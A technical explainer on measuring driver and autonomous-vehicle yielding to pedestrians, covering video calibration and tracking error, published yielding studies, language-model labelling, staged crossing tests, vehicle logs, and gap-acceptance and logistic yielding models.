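Video gives positions in pixels, which must be converted to metres to apply the rule. Intrinsic calibration corrects for lens distortion, which bends straight lines near the edge of the picture. Extrinsic calibration establishes where the camera is and which way it points. U.S. DOT's *Intersection Safety Challenge Stage 1B Validation Data* comes from a signalized intersection with 20 roadside sensors and control devices. It includes both kinds of calibration and the true positions of road users, so developers can check their results.

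On a flat road, an analyst can convert pixels to metres with a formula called a homography. If a point on the road surface appears at pixel (*u*, *v*), its position in metres is

*X* = (*h*₁*u* + *h*₂*v* + *h*₃) / (*h*₇*u* + *h*₈*v* + 1)

*Y* = (*h*₄*u* + *h*₅*v* + *h*₆) / (*h*₇*u* + *h*₈*v* + 1)

The formula has eight unknown numbers, and each point with a known position supplies two equations, so four points are enough if no three of them lie on a line. The corners of crosswalk stripes work well. It helps to measure a few extra points, especially far up the approach, to check how closely the formula predicts their positions.

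Detection software then draws a box around each road user in every frame, and tracking software links the boxes into paths. *I see you* (2022) combined YOLOv5, a widely used detector, with camera calibration to get paths from surveillance footage at seven intersections in Cusco, Peru, and collected 170 near-accidents.

The next step is to pick out encounters. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) started from about 200,000 miles of video filmed from cars, many of them around Boston. Software picked out stretches in which a pedestrian probably crossed, and the researchers discarded irrelevant clips by hand. A yielding study needs a broader filter, because this one would miss pedestrians who wait, give up and walk away, and these are among the clearest cases of drivers failing to yield. The software should flag anyone who comes within a few feet of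 the kerb while a vehicle is approaching. It should err towards flagging too much, because reviewers can discard false alarms but won't see the encounters it misses.

Someone then has to watch the clips and code each encounter. Shaon and colleagues had two people code every encounter separately, and they disagreed on 10 of 179. Haddad and colleagues held regular meetings to keep their coders consistent and had several people review ambiguous cases. In Minnesota, Li and colleagues relied on one trained coder for more than a year. This kept the coding consistent, but if the coder had misread a definition, the error would have affected the whole dataset. Having a second person code even a tenth of the clips could have helped catch such errors.

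### How tracking error changes a score

Each pixel in a camera image covers more road at greater distances. For a camera at height *H*, a pixel spanning an angle *δ* (in radians) covers roughly *δ*(*D*² + *H*²)/*H* metres of road at distance *D*. If the camera is 9 metres up, about the height of the Minnesota poles, and each pixel spans 0.05 degrees, one pixel covers 5 centimetres of road at 20 metres, 19 centimetres at 43 metres and 63 centimetres at 80 metres. Detection boxes can be off by several pixels, so positions are least reliable on the far part of the approach, where yielding opportunities begin.

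The homography also assumes that the tracked point is on the road surface. If the software tracks the centre of each car, 0.75 metres above the road, that point lines up with a patch of road beyond the car when seen from a 9-metre pole at the crossing. Every distance then comes out 9 percent too long, so a car 40 metres away appears to be 43.6 metres away. At 30 miles an hour, the scoring rule excuses a car at 40 metres but not one at 43.6, so this error would turn excused encounters into failures to yield. Tracking the point where the front tyres meet the road avoids it.

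Speed is harder to measure than position because it is calculated from two positions, each with its own error. If positions are typically off by 20 centimetres and the errors are independent, the speed calculated from two successive frames at 25 frames a second is typically off by 7 metres per second, which is too much to be useful. Measured over a full second, the error falls to about 0.3 metres per second, but it becomes harder to tell when the car began to brake, and therefore to identify forced yields. When braking began within about half a second of the pedestrian's first step, a scorer should mark which came first as unclear. Close-up video can help because hard braking makes the front of a car dip, a sign Shaon and colleagues used.

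Errors in speed also change which encounters count. At 30 miles an hour, underestimating a car's speed by 1 metre per second shortens its calculated stopping distance by about 5 metres. Shaon and colleagues rounded speeds to the nearest 5 miles an hour, which alone could change that distance by nearly 6 metres.

Li and colleagues avoided some of these problems by timing each vehicle between two known positions. This method is simple and fairly robust, but one wrong click can produce a badly wrong speed. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a top speed of 90.6 miles an hour in the Minnesota data, from streets with limits of 30 or 35. That is more likely to be a timing error than a real speed, and a quick check for implausible speeds would catch others like it.

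### What studies of human drivers have recorded

The cheapest design uses observers at the roadside, without a camera. Between August and November 2016, three observers collected data at 20 uncontrolled intersections in Milwaukee, spending two hours at each on a weekday, mostly in the early evening. They recorded 473 pedestrian crossings. In 364 of these, a driver was far enough away to stop when the pedestrian reached the kerb, and 60 of those drivers (16 percent) yielded. No drivers yielded at six of the intersections. The highest rate at any intersection was 60 percent, but this was only six drivers out of ten.

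The Milwaukee team also calculated the yielding rate for only those pedestrians who had stepped off the kerb, because under Wisconsin law a driver's duty begins with the pedestrian's first step. Drivers yielded in 54 of 298 opportunities, or 18 percent. This is close to the team's other rate, which also counts 66 people who stayed on the kerb, only six of whom drivers yielded to. Observers can write down only so much. They had hoped to record cars travelling in platoons but could not keep up, and without footage nobody can count them afterwards.

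Yang and colleagues list far more interactions, 3,314 from 18 Minnesota intersections, but nearly half came from the three intersections with standard crosswalk lines. Drivers yielded 69 percent of the time at those three, compared with 10 percent at unmarked crossings. The overall rate of about 40 percent therefore reflects the mix of sites more than the behavior of Minnesota drivers. Drivers also yielded 75 percent of the time when an oncoming driver yielded, and 3 percent of the time when an oncoming driver did not. Some of this difference may be due to imitation, but the two drivers were also facing the same pedestrian at the same crossing.

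*Understanding Factors That Influence Driver Yielding to Pedestrians*, a summary from the state transport department (MnDOT), also reports that only 4 percent of pedestrians set off before there was a sufficient gap, while more than 34 percent kept waiting after one had opened. Someone standing still at the kerb may therefore want to cross. According to the page for the *Naturalistic open-source pedestrian-driver yielding dataset collected in Minnesota*, the coded data are public and the raw video is available on request. Other analysts can therefore apply a different scoring rule to the video.

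The Austin study is the largest, with 1,296 hours of continuous video, 20,995 pedestrian crossings and 3,124 pedestrian-vehicle interactions, but it did not study uncontrolled crossings. Both intersections had traffic signals and pedestrian signals. They also had slip lanes, which let drivers turn right without going through the signal and had signs requiring drivers to yield or stop for pedestrians. The researchers combined data from these locations and also counted some failures to take care around pedestrians who were crossing illegally. After they removed incomplete records, they found that 87 percent of drivers had yielded, but this figure would be a badly misleading human baseline for a crossing with no signal.

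| Location | Crossings | Observation | Encounters | Drivers who yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 20 uncontrolled | In person, 2 hours each | 364 | 16% |
| Milwaukee and Madison | 2 uncontrolled | Midday video | 179 | 41% |
| Minnesota | 18 without signals | Video, 1 to 2 weeks each | 3,314 | About 40% |
| Austin | 2 with signals | Video, 1,296 hours | 2,767 | 87% |

### Labelling with language models

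People coded all of these encounters by hand, which is the main expense of using video. The Austin study used an ordinary security camera attached to a hobbyist computer, but research assistants reviewed the footage frame by frame. The engineer Kaan Ozbay calls manual review of a city's thousand cameras "untenable" in NYU Tandon's *New AI Language-Vision Models Transform Traffic Video Analysis to Improve Road Safety*.

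Yang and colleagues tested whether large language models could predict yielding in the Minnesota data. The models received a text description of each encounter instead of video. The descriptions came from the human coder's work and included details such as the vehicle's speed, the width of the road and the number of pedestrians. Models that accept images also received a picture of the intersection. The prompt included statistical findings from the same dataset and two worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

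This result is less impressive than it sounds because the description included the vehicle's speed. Vehicles that yielded averaged 10 miles an hour, and those that did not averaged 27. A car that slows down for a pedestrian is slow because it is yielding, so including its speed revealed much of the answer.

Accuracy is also the wrong way to judge a model used to estimate a yielding rate. The published figures imply a test set of 537 encounters with 237 yields, a true rate of 44 percent. The models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost equally accurate, at 85.5 and 85.3 percent. But DeepSeek-V3 missed many yields and would have put the rate at 35 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 counted yields that hadn't happened and would have put it at 51 percent. GPT-4o's errors nearly cancelled out, giving 46 percent. At three intersections where few drivers yielded, GPT-4o was about 94 or 95 percent accurate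 but correctly identified none of the yields.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A useful test would run the models on the video and compare the yielding rates from their output with a human coder's at each site, separately for autonomous and human-driven cars. If a model missed more yields by one group than by the other, it could create a false difference between them.

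Some papers use similar vocabulary but don't measure whether vehicles yield. The system in *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) classifies the pedestrian's intent, with a reported accuracy of 92.3 percent in 112 simulated scenes. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) uses two-second clips to predict whether a pedestrian will "cross" or "yield" in the next second, so "yield" refers to the pedestrian. *When language and vision meet road safety* (2025) describes prompts for sorting overhead video into normal traffic, near-misses and collisions, and a car that drives past a waiting pedestrian could easily count as normal traffic.

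Software can detect violations at traffic signals more easily than failures to yield. *SIND* (2022), a drone dataset from a signalized intersection in China, identifies violations from the state of the light and the moment a vehicle crosses the stop line. Yielding depends on both the vehicle and the pedestrian, including whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* describes a system that could flag vehicles that blocked a crosswalk for more than ten seconds, but it leaves checks on yielding at zebra crossings to future work.

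### Who the pedestrian is

Drivers in Austin failed to yield in 12.5 percent of interactions with pedestrians whom the coders classed as white, 16.2 percent with those classed as brown and 16.9 percent with those classed as Black. The rate was 23.2 percent for people who appeared to be over 40, about double that for young adults. It was 39.7 percent for people with visible signs of housing insecurity, such as several bags or a shopping cart, but this group had only about 58 interactions.

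Haddad and colleagues then adjusted for other factors, including whether the pedestrian was crossing legally. The chance that a driver failed to yield was still 22 percent higher for brown and Black pedestrians than for white ones, 85 percent higher for older people and 113 percent higher for people who appeared to lack secure housing. These are relative increases, so a 22 percent increase would raise a 10 percent chance to about 12 percent. Coders judged age and skin tone from video, which introduces some error.

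The Milwaukee observations showed a similar pattern by race, but most of the intersections there had either very few white pedestrians or a large majority of them. The difference could therefore reflect how people drive in different neighbourhoods rather than how drivers respond to a pedestrian's race. A staged test can separate the two explanations by having the same people cross at every site.

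A test of autonomous vehicles therefore needs more than one tester. If a young white woman tested the fleet and an older Black man tested the human drivers, a difference in yielding could be due to the tester rather than the driver. Each tester should face both kinds of vehicle at every site, in similar numbers. The team should include people of different ages and skin tones, dressed in ordinary clothes, and publish a yielding rate for each tester as well as the overall rate. The Austin results are about human drivers, so researchers should not assume that software has the same biases or that it has none.

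### How the pedestrian behaves

The pedestrian's behaviour seems to matter even more. Shaon and colleagues sorted pedestrians into three levels of assertiveness. Drivers yielded to 48 of 68 highly assertive pedestrians (71 percent), who walked into the crossing without stopping. They yielded to 25 of 82 moderately assertive pedestrians (30 percent), who stopped at the edge or in the street and watched the traffic, sometimes gesturing. They yielded to only 1 of the 29 least assertive pedestrians (3 percent), who stood back from the kerb or paid no attention to traffic.

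Some of that difference probably arises because a driver who yields early can make a pedestrian look assertive, since she has no reason to stop once she sees the car slowing. Some of the pedestrians who were looking elsewhere may not have wanted to cross. Ten of the yields were hard yields by drivers who were already close when the pedestrian arrived, and a scoring rule that leaves out cars with no room to stop would probably exclude them.

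Experiments that fix the pedestrian's behaviour don't have this problem, and they still find large effects. Shaon and colleagues cite an Alberta experiment by Harrell in which 75 percent of drivers yielded to people in bright clothes who stood just off the kerb, and 39 percent yielded to people in drab clothes who stood back from it. In an experiment by Crowley-Koch and colleagues, drivers yielded more often when the pedestrian raised or extended an arm.

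A tester can therefore change the yielding rate substantially even when the drivers stay the same. Fowler's routine in San Francisco resembles the moderate level, and it is a demanding test for Waymo's cars because they check for forward motion. Having the tester keep walking would probably produce a higher score, but it would be dangerous and would measure only how the cars respond to bold pedestrians. The best main script is one step and a stop, because it triggers the legal duty to yield in places like California without forcing the car to stop. Waiting at the kerb is a good second script, with results reported separately.

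### Running a staged crossing

Staging is worthwhile mainly because autonomous vehicles are still a small part of traffic. The Milwaukee observers saw about nine yielding opportunities an hour. If one car in 50 were autonomous, a similar crossing would give an autonomous vehicle an opportunity to yield only once every five or six hours. With staging, a tester can create an opportunity whenever an autonomous vehicle comes by.

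The distances below are for a dry, level street with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour and one lane in each direction. The tester places a foot on the road when the car is about 60 metres away, close to the minimum the Milwaukee team used.

1. The team places a start marker 74 metres before the crossing and a retreat marker 30 metres before it. Chalk on the kerb or an existing lamp post will do, since cones might make drivers slow down.
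2. A spotter chooses the vehicles by a fixed rule, such as every autonomous vehicle that arrives alone, followed by the next human-driven car that arrives alone. Testers who choose for themselves may favour cars that look likely to stop.
3. The tester waits out of sight of approaching traffic if possible, then walks to the kerb at a normal pace. When the car reaches the start marker, the tester takes one step onto the crossing, which takes about a second, and stands with arms down, looking at the car.
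4. If the car is still at full speed at the retreat marker, the tester steps back and the scorer records a failure. By this point the car has used up its chance to stop with firm but comfortable braking.
5. If the car yields, the tester crosses promptly, but only after checking that every other lane is clear.
6. A camera records the whole encounter, including the car's position when the tester's foot touches the road, so that someone who wasn't there can score it.

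The start marker leaves some room for speeding. A car at 35 miles an hour would be about 58 metres away when the tester's foot came down, which is just far enough to stop. The spotter should call off the attempt if the car is going faster than that, if another vehicle is following it closely, or if a real pedestrian or cyclist arrives. The tester's foot should stay in the gutter or parking lane, outside the car's path. Testers should be adults who have rehearsed on a closed road, and nobody should stage crossings in the dark or on wet roads. The team should ask the city for permission.

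Under these rules, staged crossings cannot test cars about 33 to 43 metres away, where the choice of reaction time matters most, because no tester should step in front of a car that close. Only ordinary video or the cars' own logs can capture those encounters.

### Vehicle logs and open driving datasets

An autonomous vehicle continuously records its speed, its braking and the positions of the people and vehicles its sensors detect. An analyst could use this log to find out when the software first detected a pedestrian and how long it took to start braking, which no roadside camera can show. The log also covers every crossing the car passes, not just the few with cameras.

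Vehicle logs are problematic evidence because they come from the vehicle being tested. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, she may not appear in its list of road users, and the worst failures to yield would be left out of the yielding rate. The raw camera images would still show her, but a company may release only the processed tracks. The company also decides what counts as an encounter, which clips to publish and which software version they come from. Researchers have used open driving datasets, such as Argoverse 2, for comparisons, but these have the same limitation. They suit research on how pedestrians and cars interact, but an outsider can't calculate a fleet's yielding rate from clips without knowing how the publisher chose them.

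In Cruise's dispute with the San Francisco police, the company's data contradicted an officer's account. A third party's recording could have helped settle the dispute.

Federal investigators have had more success when someone other than the vehicle's operator recorded the event. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used video from both a school's surveillance camera and the vehicle in its account of a collision between an automated vehicle and a student near the school. The student had crossed quickly between stopped cars, and the vehicle was travelling at 17 miles an hour before it braked and hit her. The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo after a media report that one of its cars had failed to remain stopped for a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025. NHTSA's opening summary listed only the incident from that media report and none reported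 by the manufacturer.

An outside analyst who gets access to vehicle logs should check them against roadside video. The analyst should choose a crossing and a week to film, and tell the company which ones only after filming ends. The company would then supply its logs of every pass its cars made through that crossing that week, and the analyst would compare them with the footage to see whether any pedestrians were missing from the logs and whether the speeds and times agreed.

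### Who or what was driving

A fleet's yielding rate should include only encounters in which the automated system was driving. An empty driver's seat is good evidence of that, although a remote worker may sometimes advise the car. When someone sits behind the wheel, an observer usually can't tell whether that person is driving or supervising with hands resting on the wheel. Visible sensors prove only that the car can drive itself, because companies also have staff drive such cars manually.

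Roadside video often doesn't show the driver clearly, as Shaon and colleagues found with their own recordings. Drone video doesn't show the driver's seat at all. The simplest solution is to aim a second camera, at kerb height, through the windscreen of approaching cars and have an observer note the fleet number and exact time. Reflections and tinted glass will sometimes obscure the view.

Scorers should sort autonomous vehicles into those with an empty driver's seat, those with someone in it and those whose seat they couldn't see. The analyst can calculate the driverless rate from the encounters with an empty seat. For the others, the analyst can ask the company which mode the car was in at the recorded time, and should label any result that depends on the answer as based on company data. Mixing the groups can distort the rate. If the automated system yielded 90 percent of the time and staff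 drivers 50 percent, and one encounter in five involved a staff driver, the combined rate would be 82 percent.

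## Using gap-acceptance models to infer yielding

Video shows whether the pedestrian or the vehicle went first, but not why. Judging whether an autonomous vehicle yielded requires elements of both gap-acceptance models, which describe what pedestrians do when cars keep coming, and yielding models, which describe what drivers do when someone wants to cross.

### Accepted and rejected gaps

A pedestrian's critical gap lies between the longest gap she rejected and the one she accepted. An observer can't narrow that range further, because the gaps in traffic don't lengthen in small steps until she crosses. If she arrives to find a twelve-second lag before the next vehicle and walks straight across, we learn only that her critical gap is twelve seconds or less.

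The table gives invented data for six pedestrians at a crossing where every car held its speed.

| Pedestrian | Gaps rejected (seconds) | Gap accepted (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| B | 2.4, 4.3 | 6.8 |
| C | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| D | 3.6, 5.4 | 8.3 |
| E | 2.9, 5.7 | 7.4 |
| F | 6.3, 5.9, 7.2, 6.6 | 9.5 |

Raff's method for estimating the critical gap of side-street drivers also works for pedestrians. As gap length increases, the number of shorter gaps accepted rises and the number of longer gaps rejected falls. The critical gap is the length at which the two curves cross. The count of rejected gaps includes only the longest gap each person rejected.

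| Length (seconds) | Accepted gaps shorter than this | Rejected gaps longer than this |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7.0 | 3 | 1 |

The counts are equal anywhere between 5.7 and 6.1 seconds, so the estimate is about 5.9 seconds. If we use every rejected gap instead, the curves cross between 6.3 and 6.6 seconds. The whole difference comes from Pedestrian F, who rejected four fairly long gaps. Cautious people reject more gaps than bold people, so counting every rejection gives cautious people more weight.

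### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood avoids that problem by using one pair of numbers per person. It starts from an assumption about how critical gaps vary between people. Here I^ll

 use the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*.

1. For each pedestrian, take the longest rejected gap *r* and the accepted gap *a*.
2. Choose trial values of *m* and *s*, and calculate the probability that a critical gap falls between *r* and *a*. This is *F*(*a*) − *F*(*r*), where *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose critical gap is below *x*.
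3. Multiply the probabilities for all the pedestrians. The product is the likelihood:

*L*(*m*, *s*) = [*F*(*a*₁) − *F*(*r*₁)] × [*F*(*a*₂) − *F*(*r*₂)] × … × [*F*(*a*ₙ) − *F*(*r*ₙ)]

4. Try other values of *m* and *s* until the product is as large as possible.

Pedestrian C's critical gap is between 4.9 and 6.1 seconds. If the mean were 6.1 seconds and the standard deviation 1.1, the probability of a critical gap in that range would be 0.36. With a mean of 7 seconds and the same standard deviation, it would be 0.18. Multiplying the probabilities for all six people gives 0.0030 with the lower mean and 0.0007 with the higher one, so the lower mean fits the data better. The product is largest with a mean of about 6.1 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.1. A real study would need far more than six people.

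The method still assumes that each person is consistent. Someone who rejects a seven-second gap and then accepts a six-second one would have a negative probability in step 2, so the analyst would have to leave that person out. Schroeder and Rouphail (2007), in *A Framework for Evaluating Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions at Unsignalized Crossing Facilities*, doubt that pedestrians are consistent, since the same person may stroll on one trip and rush to a lecture on another. An alternative is to model the probability of accepting each gap, which allows for both differences between people and inconsistency in the same person.

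Evidence is mixed on whether people accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. Schroeder and Rouphail cite one study in which people took more risks after 30 seconds and another in which the average accepted gap grew with waiting time. The average may have grown because bolder people crossed early, leaving more cautious people at the kerb. Caution is also why Pedestrian F waited longest and accepted the longest gap. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of many studies that found too little evidence of a direct link between waiting and risk-taking.

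### The capacity manual's formula

Engineers often need a critical gap for a street where nobody has observed pedestrians. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference on how much traffic roads can handle, calculates one from the width of the road:

critical gap = crossing length / walking speed + start-up and clearance time

The National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022), which revises the manual's method, gives the same formula, with a default walking speed of 3.5 feet per second and a default added time of 3 seconds. The National Academies' *Instructions for Spreadsheet Computational Engines* explain that the added time covers both the time a pedestrian takes to start walking after one car passes and the margin she wants before the next arrives. For a two-lane street 24 feet wide, the formula gives 24/3.5 + 3, or about 9.9 seconds.

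This is a cautious value. *Uncontrolled Pedestrian Crossing Evaluation* (Nemeth, Tillman and colleagues, 2014) points out that the formula calls for an average walking speed, but 85 percent of people walk faster than 3.5 feet per second. At 4 feet per second, the pace of the woman in the earlier example, the answer falls to 9 seconds.

People also accept much shorter gaps in experiments. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in a line and asked when they would cross. The average accepted gap was about 5.4 seconds. This average isn't a critical gap, since people often accept more time than they need, and saying when you would cross is easier than crossing. But the result suggests that the manual's formula is better for designing a street than for predicting what a particular pedestrian will do.

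The formula would also give a poor outer limit for yielding opportunities. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 132 metres in 9.9 seconds. At that distance, many pedestrians would cross without the driver's help, so the denominator would include many cars that had no reason to slow down.

### Inferring a yield from a short lag

Once we know which gaps people accept when cars hold their speed, we can judge whether a particular crossing was plausible without a yield. By the estimates from the invented data, only about 1 percent of pedestrians would cross ahead of a car that held its speed and was 3.5 seconds away when they arrived. If a pedestrian did cross then, the driver probably slowed, or she ran. About 90 percent would cross if the car was 7.5 seconds away, so a crossing in that case is hardly evidence of a yield. This check is useful where the camera shows positions well but measures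 braking badly.

Inferring yielding from gap acceptance works only if the critical gap is estimated from encounters in which cars held their speed. Suppose a car is five seconds away but slows down and takes nine to reach the crossing. An analyst who times only its arrival will record an accepted gap of nine seconds, though the pedestrian was offered five. Enough errors like this would make pedestrians look more cautious than they are and hide the yields.

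The check also misses yields that pedestrians don't use. Schroeder and Rouphail give an example in which 40 percent of pedestrians arrive to a gap long enough to cross, and 55 percent of drivers yield to the rest. The pedestrians detect only a fifth of these yields, as might happen if they were blind and the street was noisy. Out of 100 pedestrians, drivers would yield to 33, but only about seven would cross in front of a yielding car.

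A similar problem arises on any street with more than one lane. The National Academies method treats each approaching car as a new chance for a driver to yield. If 40 percent of drivers yield and only one lane has traffic, a pedestrian has a 40 percent chance of being let across by the first driver and a 24 percent chance that the first doesn't yield but the second does. If cars are coming in two lanes, both drivers have to yield, and the chance of crossing in front of the first pair falls to 16 percent. The calculation assumes that drivers decide independently, which the Minnesota data on oncoming drivers make doubtful. Still, an autonomous vehicle may well stop for a pedestrian who then can't cross because of a driver in the other lane, and it should be credited with yielding in its own lane.

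### The logistic yielding model

A yield has two possible outcomes, so analysts usually model it with logistic regression. Let *p* be the probability that the driver yields. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 75 percent means odds of 3. The model adds up the influences on the logarithm of the odds:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is something the analyst recorded, such as the car's speed, and each *β* is a coefficient that the software estimates from the data. The constant *β*₀ sets the odds when every *x* is zero. Increasing *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by *e* raised to the power *β*₁, where *e* is about 2.718. A positive coefficient makes a yield more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If *η* stands for the whole right-hand side, the probability is

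*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*η*))

The logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1 however large the sum becomes. It also makes the effect of a coefficient, in percentage points, depend on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent, but a probability of 5 percent to only about 10 percent.

### Results from North Carolina and its neighbours

In *Event-Based Modeling of Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Schroeder and Rouphail (2010) fitted models of this kind to two mid-block crossings in North Carolina. They observed drivers before and after two treatments were installed, an in-street sign and pedestrian-activated warning lights in the road surface. Drivers yielded more often to assertive pedestrians who approached briskly. They yielded less often when they were travelling fast, were in a platoon, or would have had to brake hard to stop.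 Both treatments increased yielding, though the effect of the lights may depend on whether the pedestrian activates them.

The required deceleration is the constant braking rate that would stop the car just before the crossing. For a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the crossing, it is *v*²/(2*d*), which comes from the braking part of the stopping-distance test. Including it lets the model estimate a lower probability of yielding when the car would have to brake harder, whereas a scoring rule just excludes cars that couldn't stop.

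*Empirically-Based Performance Assessment & Simulation of Pedestrian Behavior at Unsignalized Crossings* (Schroeder, Rouphail and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 27 crossings in Alabama, Florida and North Carolina. A researcher used a laser speed gun to measure each car's speed and distance as the pedestrian reached the crossing. The table shows the version of the model intended for use in other states.

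| Term | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of a yield |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1765 | |
| Speed, per mile an hour | −0.0758 | × 0.93 |
| Required deceleration, per ft/s² | −0.0328 | × 0.97 |
| Another driver is yielding | 1.1365 | × 3.12 |
| Car is in a platoon at 15 mph or less | 0.9066 | × 2.48 |
| More than one pedestrian | 0.7171 | × 2.05 |
| Pedestrian is a woman | 0.3765 | × 1.46 |
| Crossing is on a university campus | 1.532 | × 4.63 |

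The platoon term covers only slow platoons, such as queues, in which a driver loses little by stopping, so the platoon result need not contradict the earlier study.

Consider again the woman who reaches the kerb when a car travelling at 30 miles an hour is 80 metres away. The driver would have to brake at 3.7 feet per second squared, which is gentle. She is alone, the street isn't on a campus, the car isn't in a platoon and no other driver is yielding. So

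*η* = 0.1765 − 0.0758 × 30 − 0.0328 × 3.7 + 0.3765 = −1.84

and *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^1.84), or about 14 percent. If an oncoming driver were already yielding, it would be 33 percent. If the car were travelling at 20 miles an hour, it would be 27 percent.

The deceleration term deserves little weight. Its coefficient could easily be zero, and the recorded values don't all seem to use the same units. In North Carolina, for example, no car in the modelled data was slower than 10 miles an hour, and the closest was 3.9 feet from the crossing. Stopping that car before the crossing would have required a deceleration of more than 27 feet per second squared, but the highest value listed for the state is 21.5.

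A more serious limitation is that the model may be inaccurate at crossings it wasn't fitted to. Schroeder and colleagues tested it on one such crossing in each state. The model predicted that 52 percent of drivers there would yield, and about 60 percent did. An error that size could easily be larger than the difference in yielding between an autonomous fleet and human drivers, so published coefficients can't replace recordings of human drivers at the same crossings.

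### The Shanghai model

Malenje, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, used drone video of 13 crossings and a much larger sample of 11,860 observations. Their fitted equation is

*η* = 1.291 + 2.937*G* − 8.462*N* + 0.730*W* + 3.008*M* + 11.913*E*

*G* is the gap in seconds, *N* is the number of lanes and *W* is the number of people waiting. *M* is 1 if the pedestrian is waiting on the median and 0 if she is at the kerb. *E* is 1 if police cameras monitor the street. The model correctly classified 95.9 percent of the observations set aside for testing.

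For the same woman, with a gap of six seconds, two lanes and no police cameras, *η* is 2.72 and the predicted probability that a driver yields is 94 percent. The American model gave 14 percent. Drivers in Shanghai may behave differently, but the more likely explanation is that the two models measure different things.

In the Shanghai model, each extra second of gap multiplies the odds of a yield by almost 19. A longer gap makes it easier for the driver to stop, but it also makes it easier for the pedestrian to cross without the driver yielding. Malenje and colleagues included people who arrived to an acceptable gap and crossed at once. Their sample of ten observations has three yields with gaps between 10 and 14 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car 13 seconds away is about 175 metres from the crossing, and its driver has probably not reacted to anyone. The model seems to be largely predicting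 whether the pedestrian had room to cross.

That would also help explain the high accuracy. It should be compared with 74 percent, the score for guessing "yield" every time.

The coefficient for police cameras multiplies the odds by about 149,000, which isn't believable as an effect of cameras alone. The presence of cameras and the number of lanes were fixed for each street, so with only 13 streets it is hard to separate the effect of cameras from the effects of other differences between streets. The direction is plausible, since drivers have a reason to behave when the police are watching.

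### A refused gap or a failure to yield

When a pedestrian waits and the car drives past, a gap-acceptance study records a rejected gap and a yielding study records a driver who didn't yield. Schroeder and colleagues code these as a single outcome. Both descriptions can be true, but not every rejected gap is a failure by the driver, and the pedestrian's choice to wait doesn't excuse a driver's failure to yield.

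Event-based models deal with this by using the car's speed and distance when the pedestrian arrives, before either has responded. From these, the analyst works out what each could have done. The table applies the scoring rule, which assumes a one-second reaction time, to cars approaching at 30 miles an hour.

| Car's distance when she arrives | What happens next | Gap model | Yielding rate from the kerb |
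|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m (2.6 s) | Car passes, she waits | Rejected lag | Left out: no room to stop |
| 60 m (4.5 s) | Car passes, she waits | Rejected lag | Failure to yield |
| 60 m (4.5 s) | Car slows, she crosses | Left out: the car changed the lag | Yield |
| 60 m (4.5 s) | Car holds speed, she hurries across | Accepted lag | Failure to yield |
| 120 m (8.9 s) | Car passes, she waits | Rejected lag | Left out: she had time to cross |

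In the fourth row, she crossed first and the driver still failed to yield.

Forced yields also affect the measured rate. Schroeder and colleagues removed them, along with cars that had already stopped when the pedestrian arrived, because those drivers weren't deciding whether to yield to her. This cut the sample from 1,178 events to 975 and the yielding rate from 53 percent to 44 percent. Putting back the roughly 98 forced yields gives a rate of about 49 percent if they count as yields and 40 percent if they count as failures to yield, as they do in the rate from the kerb. This choice matters more for a fleet that responds mainly to people who step out.

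The method depends on knowing that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the driver could tell. Schroeder and colleagues assume both, but acknowledge that an observer can't see what the pedestrian or driver is aware of. If a woman at the kerb is reading her phone while a car passes, an observer with a speed gun can't tell whether she has given up waiting for a gap or hasn't started looking for one.

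Slowing can also be ambiguous. Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection*, studied drone video of a zebra crossing beside an intersection in Aachen, Germany. When no one was in the way, drivers still slowed from an average of 8.5 metres per second to 5.3, presumably because of the intersection. When they yielded to pedestrians, they slowed to 1.3 metres per second. The average braking was almost equally gentle in both cases, so a scorer who looked only for braking would have counted yields even when no one was in the way. The lowest speed separates the two cases much better. At such a site, an analyst should film cars passing an empty crossing and look for slowing beyond that baseline.

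A model meant to predict yielding shouldn't include how much the vehicle slowed, for the same reason that the language models' accuracy on the Minnesota data was less impressive. Speed reduction is the strongest term in Nassereddine's model of whether cyclists yield.

The hardest case to score is a car that slows for a pedestrian who stays put, and then drives on. The driver may have offered to yield and given up, or may never have meant to stop. A car that stopped fully and waited clearly gave the pedestrian the chance to cross, but if it only slowed to 15 miles an hour, video can't show which explanation is right. Scorers should give these encounters their own label and calculate the yielding rate with and without them.

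### How a pedestrian sees a slowing car

Whether she stays put depends partly on whether she can tell that the car is slowing. Newer models of crossing decisions start from what the pedestrian sees, since nobody at the kerb has a speed gun. Tian and colleagues use the rate at which the car's image widens in her view. For a car of width *w*, at speed *v* and distance *Z*, the rate in radians per second is

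*wv* / (*Z*² + *w*²/4)

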